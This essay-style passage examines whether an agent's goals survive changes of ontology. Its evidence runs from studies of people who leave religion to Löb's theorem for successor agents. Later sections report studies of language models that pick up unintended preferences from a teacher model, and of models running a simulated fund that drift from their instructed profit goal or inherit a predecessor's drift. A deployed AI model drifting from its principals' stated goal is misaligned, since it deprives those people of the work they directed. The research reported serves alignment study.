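Ngo was more pessimistic in a later discussion of which values are stable under ontology shifts. On this account, human values grew out of rules of thumb for satisfying innate drives, which evolved because they helped our ancestors reproduce. The rules rely on messy concepts, so people may find it hard to keep caring about the rules once they understand the concepts better. For instance, someone who disapproves of betting might learn that every decision under uncertainty is a kind of bet, including getting out of bed.

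That example isn't very convincing. One critic replied that buying groceries has little risk and a moderate reward, while gambling has a high risk and a high possible reward. Decision theory can describe both as bets without removing that difference, and someone who disapproves of gambling can still disapprove of it. Ngo's doubts about happiness are harder to dismiss. If happiness turned out to be mainly a signal that things had gone better than expected, it is less clear what someone who valued it should pursue.

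Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about AI alignment, replied that ontology shifts don't harm real values. On this view, if we seem to lose a value, either something in the new ontology corresponds to it after all, we valued things that went along with it, or it was only a useful rule for getting something else. We didn't stop valuing people when we learned that they are made of atoms. Ruthenis also suggested that surviving such shifts may be what makes something a value.

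If this were a definition, it would make the claim empty, because whenever someone stopped caring about something after a discovery, we could say it had never been one of their real values. Even the loss of religious faith, which both sides discussed, couldn't be a counterexample.

Another critic imagined a robot that cares only about pleasant experiences. It then learns that no one in its universe, itself included, has ever had an experience, and that experiences are impossible there. Ruthenis accepted that the universe would be worthless to this robot, but saw no problem for the claim, since the robot's values hadn't changed.

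This reply makes the claim testable, because it implies that the robot would still prefer a world with more pleasure to one with less, if such worlds were possible. We could check this by asking the robot or examining how it works. Ruthenis also described a value as a structure in the agent's mind that we could identify if we had a complete model of the agent. With such a model, we could test the claim by identifying the structure before the discovery and checking whether it is still there afterwards. If we instead waited to see what survived and called that the real value, the claim would be true by definition.

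But the robot has only kept its goal, and none of the states it values can occur. Suppose the robot is a nurse and a patient asks it for a painkiller. If the robot is completely certain about its discovery, it has no reason to give the painkiller or withhold it.

If the robot has a slight doubt, it will give the painkiller, because the patient might be in pain. Caring only about unlikely worlds does no harm here, since the best action for those worlds is also good for the patient. Martha's deal is dangerous because the best action for the unlikely worlds does harm in the likely ones. If a researcher offered the robot a one-in-a-billion chance of finding experiences somewhere in exchange for the hospital's entire supply of painkillers, the robot might well accept.

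A robot that cared about things that accompanied pleasure, such as calm patients who no longer ask for help, would also give the painkiller and would probably refuse the researcher. Before the discovery, the two robots could have behaved identically on the ward. Ruthenis's claim is consistent with both, so the hospital can't use it to determine which one it has.

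## Whether people carry their goals across easily

People have gone through many changes of ontology, and most seem to have kept much the same goals. If they translate their goals without effort, the difficulties may be limited to simple formal agents. Readers argued about this in the comments on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, lumpenspace's April 2026 essay about paperclips and translation layers.

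Lumpenspace accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it, but disputes the narrower claim that a mind that keeps reflecting on and improving itself will stay bound to a crude goal from training. The mind states such a goal in terms of its ontology, which keeps changing as the mind grows more intelligent, so lumpenspace expects the goal to change too. Part of the evidence is that evolution gave our ancestors an urge to explore the next valley, and we now use telescopes to map the early universe. But this example could also count against lumpenspace's view, since someone who explores with better instruments has arguably kept the old goal and applied it to new cases.

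Several commenters objected that people who worry about AI already think it is hard to carry a goal across a change of ontology. Lumpenspace agreed, and was surprised that they seemed to worry about this only for good goals and not for a goal like making paperclips.

### Physics students and former believers

One commenter doubted that translating goals was hard at all, pointing out that physics undergraduates don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex after a first course in quantum mechanics. Lumpenspace asked whether the course had made them orders of magnitude more intelligent. The commenter replied that if goals change only when intelligence increases that much, then the cause is the increase in intelligence, not the new ontology. Greater intelligence might change an agent's ontology and its goals separately.

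Another commenter answered that it depends on the discovery. Losing belief in an all-powerful, good creator can greatly change a person's goals. Discoveries about what a person is, such as whether "I" refers to some atoms or to a computation, also seem more likely to matter than discoveries about solid objects. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the physics students have so little trouble.

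Wei Dai, a writer on LessWrong, had offered an explanation years earlier in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*. The post begins with a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. A prankster replaces the robot's model of everyday objects with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input. The new model doesn't provide one, so the function stops with an error.

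When people learn physics, they keep their everyday model of the world and the goals that go with it, and add some rules for consulting physics in particular situations. Wei Dai argued that the everyday model has three basic kinds of thing, the self, other people and dumb matter, and that pain works in it rather like a label attached to a person. A student can calculate the energy levels of an atom in the morning, then choose a poster in the afternoon without using quantum mechanics. The student's utility function still applies to the old set of states, X, and quantum mechanics occasionally helps to predict which of those states will come next. This is goal persistence, because the student has not translated the goals into the terms of quantum mechanics.

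Wei Dai thought the arrangement rather clever because it spares us from deciding which movements of particles amount to pain. But it works only while the everyday model can describe our choices, and Wei Dai doubted that it could describe those of people who run as many copies or merge into group minds. A commenter gave the example of someone who wants to weigh everybody's views equally. Suppose 100 people vote 60 to 40, and then one of the minority makes 25 copies of themselves, all with the same opinion. If every copy counts, the minority wins 65 to 60. "One person, one vote" doesn't determine whether the copies count, and people have no general procedure for working it out.

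There may be no principled way to translate human goals into a new ontology, because evolution put our models together piecemeal. Wei Dai pointed out that many people also dislike arbitrary moral rules, so an unprincipled translation would not satisfy them.

LessWrong's entry on *ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear human example. Wei Dai disagreed, because removing gods from the everyday model leaves the self, other people and matter in place, which is a small change compared with switching to a model made of particles.

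A commenter objected that losing belief in God would be an enormous change for someone who put God's wishes above everything else. Another participant doubted that anybody's values work like that, since religious people often break what they take to be God's commands. On this view, pleasing God is one consideration among many. Suppose a believer values a Sunday morning at church at 8, with 5 for pleasing God and 3 for the company, and values a walk at 4. Without God, church is worth 3 and the walk is still worth 4, so the person stops going to church. The person values company and walking as much as before, though the neighbours may think their values have changed. The person has lost one goal and kept the others, without translating any of them into the new ontology.

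### What people keep after leaving a religion

Psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren of Hope College and his colleagues compared people who had left a religion with current believers and with people who had never had one. They concluded that leavers keep a "religious residue". Young (2020) described their three main studies in *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past*.

The first study surveyed 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about 21% of whom had left a religion. Participants rated how helpful they were and whether they would rather see a whole group do well or do well themselves. In all three places, current believers scored highest, people who had never been religious scored lowest, and people who had left a religion scored in between.

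The second study, of 1,626 people, added a test of behaviour. Participants could give part of their payment to the charity Save the Children and could volunteer for 5 to 15 minutes of extra work. Believers gave more money than leavers, who gave more than the never religious, but believers volunteered more time than both other groups. The three groups were about equal in size, with roughly 540 people in each. In groups that large, a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations would normally be statistically significant, even though it is small compared with the usual differences between people. The order of the groups is therefore stronger evidence that something remains after people leave religion than that much remains.

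Young also pointed out that the researchers had asked about religion first, which might have prompted believers and former believers to be generous. Van Tongeren thought this unlikely because the participants answered so many other questions.

The third study used yearly surveys of 31,604 people in New Zealand. Volunteers who left religion were much more likely to carry on volunteering than to stop. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if 10% of all volunteers stop in any given year, 90% of those who leave religion that year will carry on even if their volunteering never had anything to do with religion. We need to know whether volunteers who leave religion stop more often than those who stay religious.

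Later work, *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021), looked at moral views directly by measuring how far people endorse five "moral foundations" (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity). It found the same order of groups in samples of 312 and 957 people, and evidence of residue among 2,071 adolescents and young adults surveyed four times. Two of the researchers wrote in The Conversation's *Faith still shapes morals and values* that fairness was an exception, since leavers cared about it as much as believers did.

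Another study followed young Americans for 10 to 11 years, from adolescence into their twenties. Leavers again fell between the other groups on security, conformity and tradition, but didn't differ significantly on benevolence from people who had never been religious. Gayman (2021), in *‘Residue effect’*, reported that leavers were also more likely than the never religious to value independence, pleasure and achievement. Leavers may have been enjoying freedoms that their religion had restricted, though the researchers called this speculation. If so, some of their values were a reaction to the religion rather than a remnant of it.

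The residue also seems to fade. The longer people have been out of a religion, the more their morals and values resemble those of people who never had one. Lumpenspace wrote that if reflection tended not to unsettle people's narrow goals, that would be strong evidence against the essay. These results give the essay limited support, because people's values drift after they leave. But they drift towards the values of their non-religious neighbours. The essay would predict that they come to value intelligence for its own sake, and the studies show no sign of this.

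*Religious Pro-Sociality* reports an experiment with 766 Spaniards in which non-religious people gave away less money in simple games than religious people did. Non-religious people with a religious background behaved like those without one, so the experiment found no residue of that background. Only about 230 of the participants had no religion, though, so it could easily have missed a small difference between these two groups.

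### Leaving a religion without losing the concept

Most of these studies sorted people by whether they identified with a religion, not by whether they believed in God. Pew Research Center (2024) found that most Americans without a religion believe in God or some other higher power. Gayman (2026), in *New research shows God-believing ‘nones’ align closely with religious Americans*, reported the sociologist Philip Schwadel's breakdown of this group. Believers in God make up 35% of it and believers in some higher power another 28%, while agnostics account for 21% and atheists for the remaining 16%. These figures include people who never had a religion, but many of those who left one have presumably kept the concept of God.

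This could produce the residue by itself. Suppose believers in God score 10 on some value and everyone else scores 6. If half of all leavers still believe and the other half have dropped to 6, leavers average 8, halfway between the other groups, even though no individual leaver scores 8.

Schwadel's results make this a serious possibility. On many of 16 political and social questions, religiously unaffiliated people who believed in God were closer to religious Americans than to other unaffiliated people. Nautilus' *Does Belief in God, Not Political Party, Drive Conservatism* reports that this remained true after Schwadel allowed for party preference. Some views are therefore associated with belief in God rather than with religious affiliation, although a survey like this can't show that the belief causes them.

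Leavers may also have differed from other believers before they left. *Religiosity Decline in Europe* tests the idea that newer generations are less religious because they already value tradition and conformity less. If so, some leavers' values were always in the middle. Similarly, in the study of young Americans, people who joined a religion valued security even more than lifelong members did. Schwadel couldn't tell whether they had learned this from their new religion or joined because they already valued security highly.

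Following the same people over time helps, but values also change without a change of religion. *Are values stable throughout adulthood* cites a study that measured Australian adults' values twice, two years apart. If everyone had kept the same position relative to the others, the correlation between the two measurements would have been about 1. It was 0.58 for independence and 0.26 for power, though imprecise measurement probably explains some of the gap from 1. A study of people who leave a religion therefore has to compare their changes with those of people who stay.

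### Habit, company or translation

In the John Templeton Foundation's *Here's how religion imprints us even when we walk away*, Van Tongeren gave three reasons why people who leave a religion keep some residue of it. Religion provides a way of thinking that is hard to give up, people keep their habits, and they often keep their friends. Van Tongeren has friends who are no longer religious but still pause before a meal, as if waiting for someone to say a blessing. The habit remains without its original purpose, and it doesn't translate the wish to thank God into a nonreligious goal.

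A person's value can persist after its original justification has gone if it rests on habit or the company they keep, much as Goertzel hopes deleted goals will grow back. To translate the value, the person would have to find something in the new ontology that fills the old concept's role. A few findings could help distinguish persistence from translation.

| What happens | If the value rests on habit and company | If the person has translated the value |
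|---|---|---|
| The person loses touch with old friends and routines | The value fades | The value lasts |
| The person stops believing but keeps going to services | Little changes | The value may waver until the person finds a new basis for it |
| The old way of acting on the value disappears | The person stops acting on it | The person looks for another way |

An example for the last row is someone who gave to the poor every Sunday because the poor are God's children. If the giving stops when the church closes, it was probably a habit. If the person now believes that suffering matters whoever made us, and finds a food bank to support, that looks much more like translation.

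The existing evidence leans towards habit and company. The residue fades, which fits the first row, although new friends could also talk someone out of a value they had translated. *No Longer Religious, but Still Spending Money Religiously* (DeWall and Van Tongeren) reports three studies with 2,214 participants, in which people who had left religion were more inclined to buy religious products than people who had never been religious, and links this to rituals and community. But *Health trajectories of individuals who quit active religious attendance* (Jokela and Laakasuo, 2023) followed 6,592 Americans who stopped going to services and found that smoking, heavy drinking and cannabis use didn't get worse. Those habits evidently didn't depend on attendance, but they may never have depended on religion.

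Researchers could use existing data to separate the effects of belief from those of belonging to a group. *Individual-level changes in religious/spiritual beliefs and behaviors over three decades* describes British parents whose religious attendance apparently rose in their children's early years while their belief declined. According to *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, the New Zealand survey asks separately whether people believe in a God and whether they identify with a religious or spiritual group, so researchers should be able to compare people who lost only the belief with people who lost only the group. *Dimensions of Religiosity, Religious Residue, and the Philanthropy of the Formerly Religious* (2026) similarly treats beliefs, values and rituals as separate influences on whether people who have left religion give and volunteer.

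We would learn little about the hardest cases even from these comparisons. The studies mostly measure values such as fairness, tradition and security, and an atheist's ontology contains all of these, so people can go on valuing them without translating anything. A better test would follow goals that depend on God, such as a missionary's goal of saving souls, and record what the missionary pursues after losing faith. It would also have to count the goals that people dropped. If we followed *Which values are stable under ontology* in treating lost goals as never having been real values, we would count only the successes.

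### Why machines may not share the advantage

People have some protections that a machine may lack. Nobody can replace a person's whole model of the world overnight, as an engineer can with a robot's. De Blanc noted that people and other animals also rely partly on reward signals, which need no translation. Learning physics, for example, doesn't change how much a burn hurts. And people who lose a religion usually live among others who can tell them when their behaviour becomes strange. A machine surrounded by copies of itself might lack this check, because the copies could all have made the same mistake.

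Lumpenspace's question about the students also has some merit. A physics course gives students another model without making them vastly more capable, so their experience doesn't show what would happen to a mind that had outgrown its everyday concepts.

Some AI systems may be more like the students than like Wei Dai's robot. A language model learns from human writing, which describes people and posters as well as particles. It could keep its goals in everyday terms and use physics only to make predictions. Its goals would then persist for the same reason the students' goals do. It would also need a new rule if someone asked it to count the votes of 25 copies.

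## Handing the goal to a successor

Most machines are eventually replaced, and how hard it is to pass on a machine's goal depends on its successor. Suppose the maker of the robot vacuum cleaner releases a new product and wants it to pursue the old one's goal of having as many clean squares as possible.

| Successor | Example | What the goal needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy on new hardware | The old program runs in a new body with the same sensors | Persistence |
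| Modified descendant | Engineers retrain the old program to avoid pets | Persistence if its concepts stayed the same, transport if they changed |
| New system with its own concepts | A program that learned about homes from videos and has no map of squares | Transport |

The modified descendant is a difficult case because its makers may not know whether its concepts changed. A network's internal features can change a lot while its performance stays level, as they did in the grammar experiments.

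### Trusting a successor's proofs

An agent that requires proof before it trusts a successor will find it hard to trust even an exact copy of itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", a name that compares a line of agents, each building a similar one, to tiles covering a floor. Their agents act only when they can prove that an action is safe, meaning that it meets some condition.

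Building a successor is also an action, so the agent needs a proof that building it is safe. The agent can't check everything the successor will do, especially if the successor is cleverer. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called reasoning about such a successor "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who thought we couldn't predict in detail what minds cleverer than ours would do. A chess beginner can still be confident that a grandmaster will win. Similarly, the agent could argue that its successor acts only on proofs of safety, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that its actions will therefore be safe.

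The problem is the claim that whatever the successor proves is true. Let T be the proof system that both agents use, and let □X mean that T proves X. Löb's theorem, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states for any system at least as powerful as the standard axioms of arithmetic, is that

if T proves (□X → X), then T proves X.

Let X be "driving down the stairs is safe". If the old vacuum cleaner could prove "if my successor proves X, then X is true", it could also prove X outright. The same holds for every other action, so an agent that could prove its successor trustworthy in general could prove that every action is safe, and its proofs would be worthless.

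*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists three assumptions behind the theorem. If T proves A, it also proves □A (the rule of necessitation). If A → B and A both have proofs, so does B (axiom K). T can also prove that if A has a proof, so does □A (axiom 4). The theorem also requires a self-referential sentence L that means "if L has a proof, then X".

Suppose that T proves □X → X. If L has a proof, then □L has one too, and combining them gives a proof of X. So □L implies □X, which by our supposition implies X. But "if L has a proof, then X" is what L means, so T proves L. By necessitation, T also proves □L, and therefore X.

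The problem also arises outside arithmetic. Many theories of knowledge assume that whatever an agent knows is true. *Löb-Safe Logics* showed that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics.

One partial remedy is to give each successor a weaker proof system. If T₁ consists of T₀ and the extra axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, then an agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀. Repeating this step gives T₂, T₃ and so on. An agent that starts with T₅ can have five generations of successors, but the last of them uses T₀ and can't approve another.

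Yudkowsky and Herreshoff got around this limit with two constructions, according to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). Each is an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. The same paper also mentions restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite, and *Löb-Safe Logics* proposes two logics that avoid the obstacle. A cruder solution is for the successor to show its proofs. The predecessor can check them without trusting the successor, but the successor then can't act until the slower predecessor has finished checking.

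*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objected that AI had moved from logic to statistical learning. Any proof about the outside world also depends on assumed probabilities, so it is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. This is a fair reason not to expect proofs of safety for systems like language models, but it doesn't provide another basis for trusting them.

The Löbian obstacle is a difficulty for persistence, because it arises even when both agents state the goal in the same words. Transport adds a second difficulty. Suppose the old cleaner's condition is G, "at least 90 squares are clean", and its successor can prove only G′, a statement about grams of dust per square metre. Even with a perfect solution to the Löbian obstacle, the old cleaner could conclude only that G′ is true. To conclude G, it would also need G′ → G, which somebody has to supply as an axiom. If that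 axiom is a bad translation, every later proof can be valid even though fewer than 90 squares are clean.

### Choosing between descendants

Two exact copies of a system raise a further question about inheritance. In *A Structural Framework for Succession*, Shkrob (2026) asked what we can establish about inheritance before adopting any theory of identity. The framework follows a characteristic, such as a system's honesty or its authority to sign contracts, through a series of modifications such as copying and retraining.

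It separates three easily confused matters. Continuation is about which later characteristics could descend from an earlier one. A characteristic is "preserved" if it has exactly one descendant at every step, "diluted" if it survives but has several at some step, and "dead" if it ever has none. Recognition is the decision about which descendants count as heirs, and realization is about which possible descendants actually come about.

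Suppose a company has an agent that can sign contracts and replaces it with two identical copies, only one of which may sign. If swapping the copies in our description of the system changes nothing else in it, then any rule based only on that description must authorise both copies or neither.

Shkrob compares this to the two square roots of −1, i and −i. Swapping them throughout leaves every equation with real coefficients unchanged, so we can't use algebra to decide which one to call i. The real and counterfeit diamonds in de Blanc's method were tied in a similar way, but that tie was over what the goal was about rather than who inherits it.

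The company could break the tie by adding detail to the description, using a rule from outside the description (such as choosing the copy named in a deployment record), or changing the decision itself, perhaps by deleting a copy. Adding detail doesn't justify the choice. Serial numbers 17 and 18 would let us tell the copies apart but give us no reason to prefer 17.

Shkrob acknowledges that the result follows directly from the definition of a structural rule. The result also covers only exact ties, which disappear from the description once the copies receive different training. Many goals don't require choosing between the copies, since both can be honest and clean floors. The tie matters for authority that only one system can hold, and for goals that refer to the agent itself, such as keeping "this robot" charged.

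The framework has a more serious gap in how it handles translation. If a successor uses a single concept, "fine", where its predecessor had "clean" and "dry", each old concept has exactly one descendant, so both count as preserved even though the successor can't distinguish a wet floor from a dirty one. Shkrob leaves such mergers to later work. The user also has to supply the translation map by specifying which new characteristics could descend from which old ones.

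Even with that information, a lineage can be hard to audit. Shkrob proved that deciding whether any possible series of modifications would eliminate a characteristic is NP-complete if the system can never return to an earlier state and PSPACE-complete if it can. No known method solves all such problems quickly, but a real audit may be much easier than the worst case.

The number of copies is also a poor guide to safety. If a company makes one snapshot of an agent and then two copies of that snapshot, any characteristic the snapshot loses will be missing from both copies. Shkrob's "cut number" is the smallest number of failures that would end a lineage, and here it is 1 despite the two copies.

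### When the test itself changes

Shkrob's rule for recognising heirs stays fixed. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, considers a system that can also rewrite how it recognises its later versions as itself.

Perrier represents the system's state as a list of numbers and three operations on it as matrices. U updates the system, D labels its parts so that they can be told apart, and R, which is built from D, is the system's representation of itself. The commutator [U, D] = UD − DU is zero if it makes no difference whether the system updates or labels first. In that case, the update preserves the distinctions. Perrier's propagation theorem states that

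[U, R] = Σⱼ Aⱼ [U, D] Bⱼ,

where the Aⱼ and Bⱼ depend on how R is built. If an update disturbs the labels, it therefore disturbs the self-representation too, unless the terms cancel.

For example, let a system have two parts with values (a, b). D multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 2, and U swaps them. Applying D and then U gives (2b, a), but applying U and then D gives (b, 2a), so U and D don't commute. If R = D², applying R and U in the two orders gives (4b, a) and (b, 4a), so the disturbance has spread to R. If R = (D − 1.5)², R multiplies both parts by 0.25, so the order no longer matters, but R no longer distinguishes the parts.

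In a real system, the danger would be a test that changes along with the goal. Suppose each new version of a cleaner must agree with its predecessor on 99 of 100 photographs of floors. After ten new versions, the latest could disagree with the original on ten photographs, even though every version passed. If each version can also choose new photographs, the test no longer limits how far the latest version can differ from the original. Goertzel's evolving distance measure had a similar problem.

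Perrier concludes that such a system has an identity only relative to whatever we hold fixed. The theorem is short algebra and doesn't show that any system must give itself this power. Engineers already identify ordinary software from outside, using version records and cryptographic signatures, which keep working if the software can't edit them. They are good evidence of where a program came from but don't show what its goal now means.

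### Preferences that pass through numbers

Experiments on language models provide some evidence about what a successor inherits. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up another's trait from data unrelated to that trait. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeats the experiment with models that anyone can download.

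Researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these continuations and asked it for its favourite animal. They also trained a control student on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

Students generally came to favour the teacher's choice. The effect was larger when the teacher favoured a politician. Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after learning from a teacher that favoured him, compared with 0.06% for the control. But after learning from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers, it named those animals less often than the control did. Another model, Ministral 8B, hardly changed.

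The original experiments suggested that teacher and student had to share their initial weights, the numbers a network has before any training. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* by varying what the two had in common. They counted a student as affected if it gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. These are the results for their small Pythia models.

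| What teacher and student shared | Students affected | Median rise among those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not the initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

So the teacher and student don't need to share initial weights, but a preference passes through numbers much better when both are the same model. This advantage was less clear when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. With that method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

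Researchers disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole network, but Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained the whole network. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes it to the student learning a direction in its internal activity that pushes its behaviour towards the trait. In Pythia, much of the preference seems to come from how often each number appears in the teacher's lists. When Tang and colleagues replaced those lists with random numbers with the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained.

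For someone handing over a goal, this is mainly a warning that a successor can inherit preferences nobody meant to pass on. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) even found that a student sometimes acquires a different trait more strongly than the one its teacher had. But naming pandas as a favourite animal is a habit of answering a question a certain way, and these experiments didn't test whether a student would give anything up to help pandas, as it might if it had a goal concerning them. The students also already had a concept of pandas, so the preference didn't need translating into new concepts.

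### Moving a concept between models

Researchers can also deliberately move a concept from one model to another. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment in the network activity of three models from different families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma). Such a direction can be used to detect the concept (probing) or to push the model's behaviour towards it (steering). They carried the directions between models using a linear map fitted on sentences unrelated to either concept.

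The carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. The carried steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own directions, and this share was smaller than the probes' share in 11 of 12 comparisons. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. Some of the loss may come from the map.

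A goal depends more on detecting a concept than on steering, because its utility function has to identify which outcomes count. The detection results are encouraging. But suppose the target's own probe scores a true answer above a false one 97% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, so a carried probe that keeps 85% of the improvement over guessing is right about 90% of the time. Its error rate is 10% instead of 3%, which gives an agent more mistakes to exploit, like the glass that counted as diamond.

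Other attempts to move directions between models have had mixed results. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved a probe from a 70-million-parameter model to a 160-million-parameter model in the same family, where it was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, compared directions for ten kinds of behaviour in five model families and found close agreement among four of the families. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), translated steering directions usually worked better than random ones but not as well as the model's own.

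The clearest failure is in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), which reports an attempt to transfer habits of reasoning, such as self-correction, between two models of similar size. Four of the six directions had no detectable relation to the matching behaviour in the second model. Steering that model along the four main directions, at nine strengths, had no consistent effect.

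A successor may have a counterpart of its predecessor's concept but connect it differently to its behaviour, as a model can after further training. A model can also have a direction for truthfulness without having the goal of being truthful, since a good liar needs to know what is true.

### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

A successor can also receive the goal in full and still not follow it. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), language models ran an imaginary investment fund. Their instructions were to maximise profit, but stakeholders sent messages urging them to protect the environment. Once all the money is invested, drift is measured as the share in stocks that serve the wrong goal.

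Every model drifted under this kind of pressure in an earlier study, *Technical Report* (2025), by Rauno Arike and colleagues. The newer models that Menon and colleagues tested almost never drifted over 30 steps if they started with a clean record. Menon and colleagues then had an older model, GPT-4o-mini, run the fund for 30 steps, during which it drifted. They gave the newer models its record and the original instructions, and had them run the fund for ten more steps.

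Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further in the same direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had difficulty carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

In another test, the fund had to reduce emissions for 32 steps and then return to maximising profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the fund for those steps and the next ten before the newer models took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental stocks GPT-4o-mini had bought.

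The goal and its wording were the same in all these handovers, so this was mostly a failure of persistence. Some successors continued their predecessor's habits even though they had received the full statement of the goal. In subliminal learning, by contrast, a student acquires a preference without receiving a statement of it.

Some of the drift may have been a matter of interpretation. GPT-5-mini didn't recover fully with vaguer instructions, but it consistently did when the instructions stated explicitly that the whole budget counted, including stocks the fund already held. A successor that applies "maximise profit" only to new money is arguably pursuing a different goal.

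The results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the models had to put insured patients first, most of them recovered after a takeover. Menon and colleagues suggested this might be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### Asking the original

We could also try to avoid translating the goal by preserving the mind that has it. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes that an institution store an AI system, or an emulation of a human brain, and start a fresh copy whenever the institution faces an unfamiliar case or an important decision. The copy has had no chance to drift, and its file is easy to protect from copying errors. It is harder for the copy to learn enough about the new case to judge it.

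If we had preserved a physicist from 1900 who wanted a flask kept at one degree above absolute zero, we could ask whether a flask of liquid helium meets the target. The answer could depend on which of two true descriptions we gave. If we said that a thermometer in the flask reads one degree, the physicist would probably agree that it does. If we said that the atoms have as much kinetic energy as those of a gas at ten degrees, the physicist might well tell us to keep cooling.

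If y is the new state, our briefing describes it in old terms as φ(y), and the physicist supplies the value U(φ(y)). This has the same form as de Blanc's translation. The physicist takes the place of the stored formula, but φ now depends on whoever writes the briefing.

We could instead teach the physicist quantum mechanics and provide both descriptions. The physicist would then go through the change of ontology we were trying to avoid, and would have to translate the goal. This may still be the best option, because the physicist knows a lot about the goal and, unlike a stored formula, can remember what the flask was for, ask questions, and admit to having no view.

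*AGI and Lock-in* suggests briefing several copies differently, letting some advise on how to brief the others, and then having them discuss the case. This could reveal when the old goal leaves a question open. If every copy gives the same answer despite the different briefings, the answer probably comes from their shared values. If the copies told about the thermometer say yes and those told about the atoms say no, the difference comes from the briefings.

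The report also suggests a majority vote, which can remove random drift just as it can remove random copying errors. But a vote would be a poor way to settle the disagreement about helium, because the result would depend on how many copies received each description.

When a case stays unclear, a cautious institution could accept a worse but harmless outcome. For example, people who can't agree whether 25 copies of a voter should have 25 votes could ban copying before elections. It would be harder to avoid a question that comes up in ordinary work, such as which kind of dirt a cleaner should remove first.

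A busy successor can't consult the original about every case, so it has to decide which ones to refer. If it has misunderstood the goal, the cases it gets wrong may not seem puzzling, and so it won't refer them.

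## Testing whether the goal arrived

Somebody other than the successor has to check whether the goal arrived. The obvious first test uses cases that the old system has already judged. Suppose the maker of the vacuum cleaner shows its new product 1,000 floors that the old one rated, and the two agree about all of them. If they disagreed about 0.3% of such floors, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no disagreements in 1,000, so the true rate of disagreement is probably below 0.3%.

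This test is easy to run, and it catches large errors, such as a successor that prefers dirty floors. But the 0.3% applies only to floors chosen the same way as the 1,000, so it doesn't cover curtains, which the old cleaner never rated, or whatever the successor produces when it searches for the highest score.

### There and back

We can also translate the goal into the new ontology, translate it back, and compare the result with the original. This requires a map in each direction but no labelled cases. For the corridor, de Blanc found both φ, which we used to translate goals, and φ⁻¹, which assigns old cells to new ones.

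Take the goal of standing in the second cell. φ gives new cell 2 a value of 1, new cell 3 a value of 0.503 and the other cells nothing. φ⁻¹ counts the old second cell as new cell 2 with probability 0.715 and as new cell 3 with probability 0.270, so the value that returns to it is

0.715 × 1 + 0.270 × 0.503 ≈ 0.851.

The old third cell counts as new cell 3 with probability 0.283, and new cell 3 has a value of 0.503. Translating the goal back therefore gives the old third cell a value of 0.283 × 0.503 ≈ 0.142, although the original goal gave it zero. De Blanc published the product of φ and φ⁻¹, which lets us work out the result for any goal.

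| Goal | Old utilities | Utilities after the round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.001, 1) |
| Stand in the second cell | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0.851, 0.142, 0) |
| Get as far right as possible | (0, 1, 2, 3) | (0, 1.119, 1.857, 3) |

The right end returns almost intact. The second-cell goal has changed enough to affect some choices. With the returned utilities, an agent would rather stay in the third cell, worth 0.142, than take a 10% chance of reaching the second cell and otherwise end up at one end of the corridor, which is worth 0.085. With the original goal, it would take the chance. (The published product also gives the left-end goal a value of 0.137 in the third cell. This looks like a misprint, because multiplying the two maps gives 0.001.)

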